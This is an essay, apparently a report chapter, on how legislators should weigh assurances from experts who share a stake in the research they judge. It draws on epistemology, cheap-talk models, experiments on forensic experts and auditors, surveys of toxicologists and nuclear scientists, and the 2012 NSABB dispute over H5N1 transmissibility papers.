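Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a novice listening to two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence that might justify trusting one more than the other:

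- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. Goldman thought the novice could still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other offers none in return, the first probably knows more. He warned that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because experts can be coached to give them. But a debate requires someone willing to argue the other side. If the only people skilled enough to find a flaw in an argument would rather not look for it, the novice hears no rebuttal and may wrongly conclude that the argument is strong.

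Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treated them as a form of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have learned the methods and accepted the claims those authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate in virology is excellent evidence that its holder can grow a virus, but if the field underrates the risk of accidents, its graduates have probably learned to underrate it too.

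Goldman's rule for using evidence about interests is common sense: if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the novice should favour the other. Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The second figure looks suspicious because it is so much lower than the first. If companies had paid for every study, readers would have had only the 5 per cent figure and could not have told whether the drugs were good or the studies were slanted.

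Goldman thought that individual financial interests mattered less than "a bias that might infect a whole discipline", partly because outsiders find such a bias harder to see. He wrote that a field might exclude certain viewpoints, and so fail to gather some of the relevant evidence or to appreciate its importance. Its members might also habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to improve their funding prospects, especially when talking to outsiders. A field that competes with neighbouring sciences for money might apply lax standards to its own results. Goldman offered no remedy, and wrote that novices would struggle to detect such a bias or to judge the accusation when rival experts made it.

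A shared stake weakens track records less than it weakens the other kinds of evidence. Goldman's example was an eclipse forecast for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists could judge the forecast in 2000, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, a customer who knows nothing about air conditioning can see whether a repaired machine works, even if the mechanic has an interest in saying it does. But the record has to concern the question at hand. Virologists have a long record of identifying viruses, and AI developers have one of building software that does what customers want, but neither record shows how well they estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

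### What ten assurances are worth

Agreement among experts is the evidence that legislators most often hear about, and Goldman showed mathematically that it can be worthless. Let H be the claim that the work is safe, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Once a novice knows what X believes, Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

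Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's blind follower fails this test because the follower agrees either way. A less slavish Y also fails if Y would agree with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X was right. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y passes the test by running a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons and considering objections that X never thought of.

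Goldman was mainly concerned with experts who take their opinions from one another or from a common leader. A shared interest might have the same effect on people who have never met, as some invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose a legislator is 70 per cent confident that a line of work is safe. A disinterested expert would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. If this expert calls it safe, the legislator's confidence should rise to

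(0.70 × 0.90) ÷ (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.63 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

An expert with a stake in the work would call it safe 98 per cent of the time if it were safe and 70 per cent of the time if it were not. This expert's assurance should raise the legislator's confidence only to

(0.70 × 0.98) ÷ (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.686 ÷ 0.896 ≈ 0.77.

Now suppose ten such experts all say that the work is safe. If they make their mistakes independently, each assurance multiplies the odds that the work is safe by 98 ÷ 70, or 1.4. Ten assurances multiply the odds by about 29, which raises the legislator's probability that the work is safe to 0.985. But if a common bias leads all ten to be wrong on the same occasions, the last nine assurances add nothing and the probability stays at 0.77. A legislator who wrongly treated the experts as independent would put the chance that the work is unsafe at 1.5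 per cent, when it should be 23 per cent.

A common interest doesn't guarantee that experts will make the same mistakes. Ten people could each lean towards reassurance but make mistakes on different occasions, in which case 0.985 would be correct. The lower figure requires their mistakes to coincide. Suppose that when work is unsafe, the evidence of danger is plain 30 per cent of the time and debatable 70 per cent. Every expert with a stake admits the danger when the evidence is plain, and gives the work the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is debatable. Whenever one of them is wrong, all of them are, even though none of them lies or copies anyone.

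This seems a fair description of how an interest would affect honest people, but a legislator can't be sure that it applies to a given field. A legislator who thinks the ten experts are equally likely to err together or independently should end up about 85 per cent confident. After hearing from one interested expert, the legislator would do better to consult a disinterested one than nine more interested ones. If the disinterested expert independently concluded "safe" too, confidence would rise from 77 to 94 per cent.

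Goldman thought novices could often presume that scientists are partly independent, because scientists criticise one another's work. That presumption is reasonable for most scientific questions, since a researcher can make a name by overturning a rival's result. It is less reasonable when the result allows everyone in the field, including any potential critic, to continue their work.

### Anderson's criteria for citizens

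Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argued that a citizen with a high-school education and access to the web can usually find out whom to believe by assessing scientists' expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism, and then checking whether the trustworthy ones agree.

Anderson ranked expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field. The weight a citizen should give to testimony rises most steeply over the top three levels, which begin with scientists who regularly publish research in the field. Signs of high standing include citations, prizes and major grants. In hazardous research, grants can also indicate a stake in the work. Someone who has won several to study how viruses spread probably knows more about the subject than almost anyone, and also has more to lose if the government stops funding it. A statistician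 who checks the field's calculations ranks four levels below its leaders but may have no stake at all. A legislator who simply followed the ranking would tend to pick the witnesses with the most at stake.

Anderson put conflicts of interest first among the signs that cast doubt on a scientist's honesty. When a whole field shares the interest, this sign counts against nearly everyone in it, so it gives no reason to trust one member over another. Her other signs of dishonesty are things a particular person has done, such as faking data, quoting selectively or misrepresenting opponents. These are just as useful in a field with a shared stake, provided someone outside it is willing to check.

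Anderson's test of responsiveness also still works in part. In her example, someone who denies evolution insists that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossil ancestors of the whale, and the denier repeats the original claim. A layperson who knows no anatomy can see that the denier hasn't answered, and legislators can watch for the same failure at a hearing. But Anderson also wanted scientists to be accountable to the community of inquirers, through peer review and by sharing data. A virologist could satisfy every reviewer about an experiment's methods without anyone asking whether its purpose justified the risk.

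Anderson advised citizens to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts and to suspend judgement until there is one. They can find it in reviews of published research, surveys of experts, and reports from scientific academies. She called a consensus robust when the vast majority of diverse inquirers reach the same conclusion, because diverse people check one another's biases. She meant diversity of fields, methods, evidence and styles of thinking. It seems natural to add diversity of interests. By that standard, agreement among a thousand virologists that virology is safe is a weaker consensus than the same agreement among a smaller group that includes epidemiologists, biosafety specialists and people who left the field.

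Anderson tested her criteria on climate change, where they work well. She cited a study in which 97 to 98 per cent of researchers with at least 20 publications in climate science accepted that human activity is warming the planet. Some prominent dissenters took money from the oil industry, so evidence about interests helped to distinguish the two sides.

### How much a biased expert can convey

The calculations above assume that an expert says either "safe" or "unsafe", at fixed rates. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel asked what a biased expert would say if any message were possible. In their model, the expert knows the truth and sends a message to a decision maker, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either of them and the decision maker cannot check it, which is why economists call this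 cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel found that the expert will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard example in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT. The truth, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For hazardous research, θ could stand for how safe the work is, and the action, a, for how freely the legislator allows it. The legislator wants a to equal θ, while the expert wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the expert's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between a and their ideal action.

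Complete honesty cannot last in this situation. If the legislator believed every number, an expert with a bias of 0.05 would add 0.05 to each one. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.05, the expert would add more, and exact numbers would lose their meaning. Vague statements can remain credible, because the expert must choose between statements that lead to very different actions. An expert who wants slightly more freedom than the legislator would grant may choose to admit that the work is "risky" rather than call it "fairly safe" and get much more freedom than the expert thinks wise.

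For this to work, an expert who sees a truth exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. It follows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be greater than zero, N ranges are possible only if

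2N(N−1)b < 1.

The largest whole number N that satisfies this is the number of messages the legislator can usefully distinguish. The last column below shows how much the advice reduces the legislator's average squared error, compared with no advice.

| Bias b | Messages N | Ranges of θ | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0–0.10, 0.10–1 | 27% |
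| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | 0% |

With a bias of 0.05, the expert can still convey most of what the legislator needs. With a bias of 0.2, the expert can only say whether the work falls in the most dangerous tenth of possibilities, and with a bias of 0.25, the expert can convey no information. The ranges the expert can report are widest at the safe end, so reassurance from an expert who favours the work is always vaguer than a warning. In this example both parties do better when the message is more informative, so an expert with a stake has a reason to welcome checks that make his or her word more credible.

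These results apply to a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that a longer exchange can improve the outcome for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, a range that includes 0.25. A hearing with several rounds of questions might therefore get useful information from an expert whose written statement would provide none.

Nobody can measure a virologist's b, so the figures are only illustrative. The model also assumes that the legislator knows the bias and allows for it. A legislator who doesn't may believe the inflated number. But experts can often show outsiders verifiable evidence, which the model rules out. The legislator would learn nothing from experts whose interests were directly opposed to the public's, but few experts are in that position. Virologists and AI researchers would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they agree with everyone else about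 avoiding the worst outcomes, even if they would accept somewhat more risk.

In "A Model of Expertise" (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether consulting a second expert would help a decision maker. In their model, both experts know the truth and speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker gains no more from consulting both than from consulting the less biased one alone. Roughly, when the first expert overstates how safe the work is, the second has little desire to correct the claim. An expert with the opposite bias wants to correct it, so the decision maker can gain by hearing both. A legislator choosing a second witness might therefore learn more from a committed critic than from another virologist, even though neither is impartial.

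Wolitzky describes a way around the problem of like-minded experts. The decision maker asks two experts for the truth at the same time and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike. Neither expert then gains by exaggerating alone. A legislator could in theory threaten to ban all the work if two virologists gave different estimates. But the scheme needs experts who know the exact truth and do not coordinate. Real experts honestly disagree about rare disasters, and members of the same field read one another's papers and meet at conferences. The threat would push them to hide their uncertainty and agree on a common answer.

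### The objection that everyone has a stake

If legislators disqualified every witness with a stake, they would have nobody left to ask. All experts gain from their fields. Cardiologists earn more if people believe in treating heart disease, but hardly anyone thinks patients should therefore ignore them. Critics of hazardous research have interests too. A campaign group needs donations, an academic critic may build a reputation on warnings, and a scientist in a neighbouring field may hope to receive the money that virologists lose.

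The objection defeats any simple rule against interested experts, but it does not show that all interests are equally troubling. "Conflicts are not binary," the National Academies committee wrote. It judged their severity by how likely the interest is to influence a decision and how much harm could result. Those two considerations lead to four questions about when a stake is disabling, meaning serious enough that an outsider should consult the expert but no longer defer to them.

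One consideration is whether the expert's gain depends on the particular verdict. A surgeon who charges by the operation earns more if a patient has one, while a cardiologist on a fixed salary earns the same either way. The committee considered shares in a small biotechnology company more worrying than an occasional small fee, because a single trial result may make the shares soar or become worthless. It was also more concerned about payments that add to a person's income than about those that support a whole institution. A finding that an experiment is too dangerous would end that experiment, but it might not harm most virologists, since only a few laboratories do the work of most concern. Virologists' shared stake may therefore be weaker than objectors to their research suppose, though it would grow if virologists feared that restrictions would spread to ordinary work.

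The effect of a shared stake also depends on how much latitude the expert has. The committee observed that there is less room for improper influence when researchers follow standard methods. A virologist explaining how a filter works has little freedom to shade the answer, but one estimating the chance of a pandemic can choose among many defensible assumptions, and a stake in the work may affect each choice.

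It also matters whether mistakes come to light. A surgeon whose patients keep dying will eventually attract notice, whatever the surgeon says about the operation. Other people can also check the claims of climate researchers, who critics can say share a stake in alarming the public. In 2003, two critics challenged a reconstruction of past temperatures that showed a sharp recent rise. Anderson recounts that the National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers published new work with the errors corrected, and scientists using other methods also found that the recent warming was unprecedented. Climate researchers may well want grants, but a grant can pay for measuring temperatures whichever way they turn out. Estimates of the risk from a novel virus or AI system are much harder to check, because years without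 a disaster are compatible with both a tiny risk and a worrying one.

Critics of hazardous research do no better on this count, and may do worse. If the government stops an experiment because of a false alarm, nobody will learn that the experiment would have been harmless or be able to identify the people a resulting vaccine would have saved. Legislators therefore have reason to discount critics' confidence too, while still using critics to find weaknesses in the virologists' case.

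How closely experts' interests match the public's depends partly on who would be harmed. Laboratory workers would be the first to catch an escaped virus, which gives virologists a strong reason to care about containment. But most of the later victims would be strangers, so a researcher could weigh the personal risks and rewards accurately and still accept far more danger than the public would.

A larger possible harm raises the confidence that a legislator needs before accepting an expert's word, even though it does not by itself make the expert less reliable. If the work could start a pandemic, even the 98.5 per cent from the earlier example may be too low. Large harms can also strengthen the field's stake. A report of a minor hazard may lead only to better gloves, but a report of a possible catastrophe may lead legislators to stop the whole line of research. The field would therefore lose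 the most from the finding that the public most needs to hear.

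## Experiments and surveys on how a stake affects expert judgement

A legislator deciding how much to discount a virologist's assurance needs to know how much having a stake usually changes what honest, competent people conclude. Psychologists have tested this on forensic experts and auditors, and survey researchers have compared scientists who work for different employers.

When insiders see less danger than outsiders do, their stake may have changed their judgement (influence), or people who already saw little danger may have been readier to join the field (self-selection). Or the insiders may know more, and the danger may really be small. Suppose 70 per cent of a chemical company's scientists call its product safe, while only 50 per cent of university scientists do. Any one of these explanations, or a mixture of them, could produce that gap.

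How a legislator should respond depends on why company scientists disagree with university scientists. If the stake has influenced the company scientists, the legislator should discount their view, and might get a better one by removing the stake. If people who already held that view chose to work for companies, removing the stake would not change their opinion. If the company scientists know more, the legislator should believe them over the university scientists.

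Experimenters can isolate a stake's influence on judgement by assigning stakes at random. People on each side then start with the same opinions and knowledge on average, so any large difference that appears later probably comes from the side they were on.

### Forensic experts and auditors

Courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous an offender is. Bias is hard to study in real cases because lawyers seek out experts they think will support their side. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie used an elaborate deception to avoid this problem.

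Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, there were four files, all from real past cases. The experts used two well-researched risk assessment instruments, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

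The largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent expected if the sides didn't differ. The other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claimed the effect only for "some forensic experts". Their comparison doesn't show how far either side's scores had shifted from those a neutral expert would have given.

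Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the participants still did not see themselves as biased. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, described the usual attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". These experts seem to have lacked what Hardwig called epistemic self-assessment, at least about this influence on their work.

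Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found a smaller effect among 139 professional auditors. They gave the auditors five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules provided no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company slightly more when it was the client, but that difference was not statistically significant.

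These auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The client was also imaginary and could not reward them, so a real client might have had more effect. But the experiment could not show whether the auditors believed their answers or were just doing what they thought the client's auditor should do.

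### Whether people believe their own biased judgements

Moore and colleagues tested private beliefs in two further experiments, using members of the public instead of auditors. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. Everyone in a group read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and agents whose estimates came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

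The sellers' agents privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents put it at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The experimenters also varied how agents earned their money. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's result, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. In the other experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed $9 and gained nothing from helping the client. The sellers' agents still gave a private value of $16.5 million, compared with $11.3 million for the buyers' agents. Offered a bet on their accuracy, 57 per cent of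 agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment, because the sums were a few dollars and each combination of role and payment contained only about nine agents. It does show that taking a side can bias private judgement even without a financial reward. Selling a shareholding therefore might not restore a researcher's neutrality, because the researcher would still belong to the laboratory and want its work to succeed.

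Moore and colleagues suggest that the agents could not set their role aside because people who first take in information as partisans have trouble recalling it neutrally. They cite a 1995 paper by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Its participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident and predicted what a judge would award. Their predictions favoured their own side, but much less so if they read the case file before learning which side they were on.

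This matters for hazardous research because most scientists read most of the evidence about their field after joining it. A virologist may first encounter the arguments about laboratory accidents as a doctoral student in a laboratory that does the hazardous experiments. An outside reviewer who reads the same evidence before acquiring any stake may be less affected, but will also understand less of it.

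### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

The usual case for disclosing a conflict of interest is that people who know about an adviser's bias may be able to correct for it, even if the adviser can't. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

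Cain and colleagues found that people generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice has a reason to exaggerate, and may feel that the warning makes exaggeration fair. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers ran further experiments on these two mechanisms, which they called strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. If an adviser adds $4 to an estimate after disclosing a conflict and the listener subtracts only $2 in response, the listener ends up worse off than without the disclosure.

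Later experiments have given conflicting results. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They too concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggested that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Other researchers have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce its bad effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an intellectual stake in defending the original finding, which he helped to produce, but the objection is a good one. A listener who knows that an adviser is lying can ignore the advice, but a legislator usually faces a sincere expert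 and doesn't know how biased that expert is.

The coin-jar experiments also seem less relevant to sincere experts because strategic exaggeration requires an adviser to know the truth and overstate it. A virologist who honestly believes that an experiment is safe is not exaggerating by saying so. The finding that listeners discount advice too little is more worrying because it applies to both sincere and insincere advice. It is a reason to doubt that rules on disclosure and recusal can rely on disclosure alone.

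### Drug companies and toxicologists

Experiments last an hour or two, so to learn how a stake affects expert judgement over a career of decades, researchers have to compare people or studies that were not randomly assigned to a side.

Drug trials offer the largest body of evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined many earlier comparisons of trials sponsored by drug and device companies with trials that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. The gap is much smaller than in the cancer-drug comparison that Goldman cited, but the review covers far more of medicine. Differences in trial quality, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the gap. Influence could explain it, for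 instance if companies chose weak rival treatments for comparison. But companies may also know which of their products are promising and pay to test only those, in which case the gap would reflect both selection and better knowledge.

Toxicologists often disagree about what animal tests show. In a survey published in 1992, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic questioned 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, an abbreviated account of that survey, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did.

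Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues then ran similar surveys in Canada and Britain. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports replies from 150 of the 490 members of the Canadian society, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) reports replies from 312 of the 857 members of the British one. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and how many agreed that a chemical shown to cause cancer in animals can reasonably be expected to cause it in humans.

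| Country and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, animal reactions in general | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Canada, cancer | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain, animal reactions in general | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| Britain, cancer | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Canadian toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests about as much as other toxicologists did until a test found cancer. The share who trusted the tests then fell by 26 percentage points in industry, compared with 12 or 13 points in other sectors. In Britain, it fell by 22 points in industry and 15 in government, and rose slightly in universities. Doubting a method mainly after it produces a result that is bad for one's employer looks suspicious.

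But the doubt could also be justified. Laboratories often give animals very high doses, which can cause cancer by damaging tissue in ways that ordinary exposure would not. In the British survey, 85.5 per cent of all toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate human risk for reasons of this kind. Industry toxicologists have more experience of testing products, which may have given them good reason to discount such results. Government toxicologists, who have no product to sell, also showed a drop.

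The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The Canadian comparison had between 37 and 60 people in each group, so chance alone could account for a gap of 16 points. But all three surveys found differences in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern. The surveys also show why an employer's name is a poor measure of influence. Women made up 38.1 per cent of the British academics but only 22.9 per cent of those in industry, and women rated almost every hazard as riskier than men did. Some of the gap between employers may therefore reflect their different proportions of men and women. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the differences between employers were real, but said they could not separate the causes.

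### Scientists who disagree about nuclear risks

Nuclear waste resembles hazardous research more closely than a single chemical does, because in both cases people fear a rare and serious accident. In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Regardless of field, scientists in universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. These differences were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not be large.

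The scientists belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and lived in Colorado or New Mexico, according to *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues on what appears to be the same survey. About 70 per cent of those contacted replied, far more than in the toxicology surveys. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research, paid for the work. As a group, the scientists were less worried than the public. Thirty-one per cent of them thought the temporary storage of nuclear waste carried extreme risk or a lot of risk, compared with 59 per cent of the general public.

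Better knowledge might explain that gap between scientists and the public. It would explain the gap between employers less completely, because the employer mattered even among people in the same field. Still, a physicist at a private laboratory may know more about nuclear waste than a physicist at a university. The survey also doesn't show whether the job or the opinion came first. Scientists with different employers differed in their willingness to impose risks on people who had not consented, and many people form moral views like that before they choose a job. It is therefore plausible that scientists chose employers that suited their views, though they could also have picked up those views from colleagues.

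Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, compared two groups whose interests were further apart: 872 scientists and engineers at four national laboratories, and 865 scientists in an activist network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised nuclear programmes. Everyone had at least a master's degree. The researchers asked how low doses of radiation relate to cancer, which matters because stricter assumptions could add enormously to the cost of cleaning up nuclear sites. Among the laboratory scientists, 70.2 per cent thought it most likely that doses below some threshold do little harm, compared with 47.7 per cent of the activists.

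Self-selection must explain some of this, since people join a campaigning organisation because they agree with it. Barke and colleagues also mention peer influence and the organisations' own interests, but their data can't separate these explanations. Better knowledge is unlikely to explain the laboratory scientists' confidence. In 2005 a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that the case for a rival model, in which even small doses carry some risk, had grown stronger. Nearly half the laboratory group were engineers, so many of them probably had no special knowledge of how radiation affects cells.

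The researchers then asked which assumption the government should use when setting safety standards. Among those who gave an opinion, 53 per cent of the laboratory scientists and 50 per cent of the activists chose a stricter assumption than the one they thought most likely to be true. Fewer than 1 per cent in either group chose a laxer one. Laboratory scientists were therefore as willing as their critics to err on the side of caution, but they still preferred laxer standards on the whole because their view of the facts was more reassuring. A legislator who asked only whether these scientists cared about safety would have missed this difference in factual beliefs, which was the more important one.

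### From these studies to catastrophic risks

Only the experiments can isolate a stake's influence on judgement, and none of them asked about a catastrophe. The forensic experts are the closest match because they were experienced professionals estimating a danger to other people. However, they had scoring instruments to guide them, while a virologist estimating the chance of a pandemic has none and must choose among many more assumptions. This leaves more room for a stake to affect the estimate.

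A modest bias can greatly change an estimate when the risk is very uncertain. Suppose that experts' estimates of an annual risk vary so widely that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten. A gap of 0.85 standard deviations, the largest that Murrie found, would then separate two groups' typical estimates by a factor of about seven (10 to the power of 0.85), such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 7,000. No evidence shows that the effect would be the same size for catastrophic risks, but even a small effect could change a decision.

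Other differences suggest that the experiments exaggerate the problem. Part of the job of Murrie's experts and Moore's agents was to serve a client in a dispute. Most scientists have no opponent to beat, and their colleagues have years to challenge their mistakes. Scientists would also suffer in a catastrophe themselves, while nobody in these experiments would have suffered from a wrong estimate. But scientists are much more attached to their fields than participants are to a stranger an experimenter has just introduced. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a review of research on risk, holds that worldviews and values influence scientists' views most when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise, and estimates of unprecedented disasters are surely near those limits.

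Surveys of AI researchers and of virologists have the same weakness as the surveys of toxicologists, because they question people who have already chosen the field. Researchers could learn more by asking doctoral students about the dangers before they choose an employer, and again five years later. If the students who joined AI companies were less worried from the start, that would be evidence of self-selection. If they became less worried after joining, the cause could be the influence of their stake or what they had learned on the job. Surveying people who later left would help separate those explanations, since they would keep most of their knowledge but lose much of their stake.

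## Virologists, research funding and the transmissibility experiments

No well-known survey has asked a representative sample of virologists how dangerous they think transmissibility research is, or compared the views of those who do it with those who don't. Outsiders have to infer these views from how the field has behaved. Since 2011, virologists have repeatedly asked governments to rely on their judgement about these experiments. American officials did so in 2012, hesitated in 2014, and suspended federal funding for the most worrying work in 2025.

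### What virologists stand to lose

The National Institutes of Health recommended research on influenza transmission in 2006, before anyone had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Jacobsen, Mattison and colleagues (2014), who recount this in *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective*, think scientists should have started discussing then what would follow if the experiments worked. NIH later funded both Ron Fouchier's project and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's. In 2009, Kawaoka's university also announced a $9.5 million award from the Gates Foundation for an international search, under his direction, for mutations that could warn of a flu pandemic.

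Grants like these pay for junior researchers' salaries, ferrets and secure laboratories. NIH research grants usually run for up to five years, and an 18-month pause uses up nearly a third of a five-year grant. A doctoral student whose work is stopped in the second year must find another topic or finish late, with fewer papers to show an employer. The head of the laboratory then applies for the next grant with fewer results than rivals in countries where the work continued. A group known mainly for flu transmission has fewer other projects to move people to than one that studies several viruses.

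Only the few laboratories that do the work of most concern face losses of this kind. Other virologists have a weaker stake, which comes from their dependence on NIH. On 30 December 2011, Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and the NIH director, Francis Collins, defended the bird flu experiments in a *Washington Post* article, "A flu virus risk worth taking". Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes the work and writes weekly essays for Biosafety Now, claims in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that after this no virologist could express an opinion either way. He doesn't say how many colleagues kept quiet, and by the end of 2013 he had signed a letter disputing the benefits, so not every virologist stayed silent. But anyone who applies for NIH grants has an obvious reason not to quarrel with its leaders.

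In a November 2012 article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Fauci wrote that supporters of the research had a responsibility to answer public concerns "thoughtfully and respectfully", but he worried that doing so might delay or even halt important experiments.

NIH also helped run the oversight. It had recommended and funded this kind of research, and its leaders had defended it in print. Its staff then planned the meeting at which NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, decided whether publishing the results was too dangerous. One of the board's members said that NIH had steered the board, though none of this proves it.

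### The board that changed its mind

In December 2011, NSABB recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to recreate the two viruses. Only vetted experts would have received the full papers. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva the following February favoured full publication. The US government then asked the board to reconsider because the researchers had revised their papers and supplied new information. At a meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012, the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to do the same with Fouchier's.

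In its statement on the decision, NSABB (2012) said that the revised papers did not appear to give anyone an immediate means of misusing the research. The members had also seen new evidence that understanding particular mutations might improve international surveillance, and they thought preparing for a pandemic depended on countries sharing information freely. They still saw some potential for misuse, but the new information had changed how they weighed the risks against the benefits.

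Two weeks later, someone leaked a six-page letter that Michael Osterholm, a board member, had written to NIH. Osterholm, who directs an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, believed that NIH had designed the agenda and the list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". According to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he denied suggesting a sinister motive. He thought officials had cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing the risks.

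Osterholm objected to the choice of experts on reverse genetics, a set of techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The board needed to know whether people without great skill or resources could use these techniques to repeat the experiments. Osterholm wrote that the experts who addressed this question did the same type of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka and would be affected by the board's recommendations. He wanted "disinterested" experts to advise the board instead.

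Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, rejected the charge point by point. The table sets his complaints beside her replies, as reported in CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda and speakers favoured full publication. | Members received a draft agenda on 21 March, and Osterholm sent no comments. |
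| No disinterested expert explained how easily others could repeat the experiments. | The board's own members are experts, chosen for their ability to give impartial advice. |
| Nobody from the front line of H5N1 surveillance and control spoke. | A US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official represented that work. |
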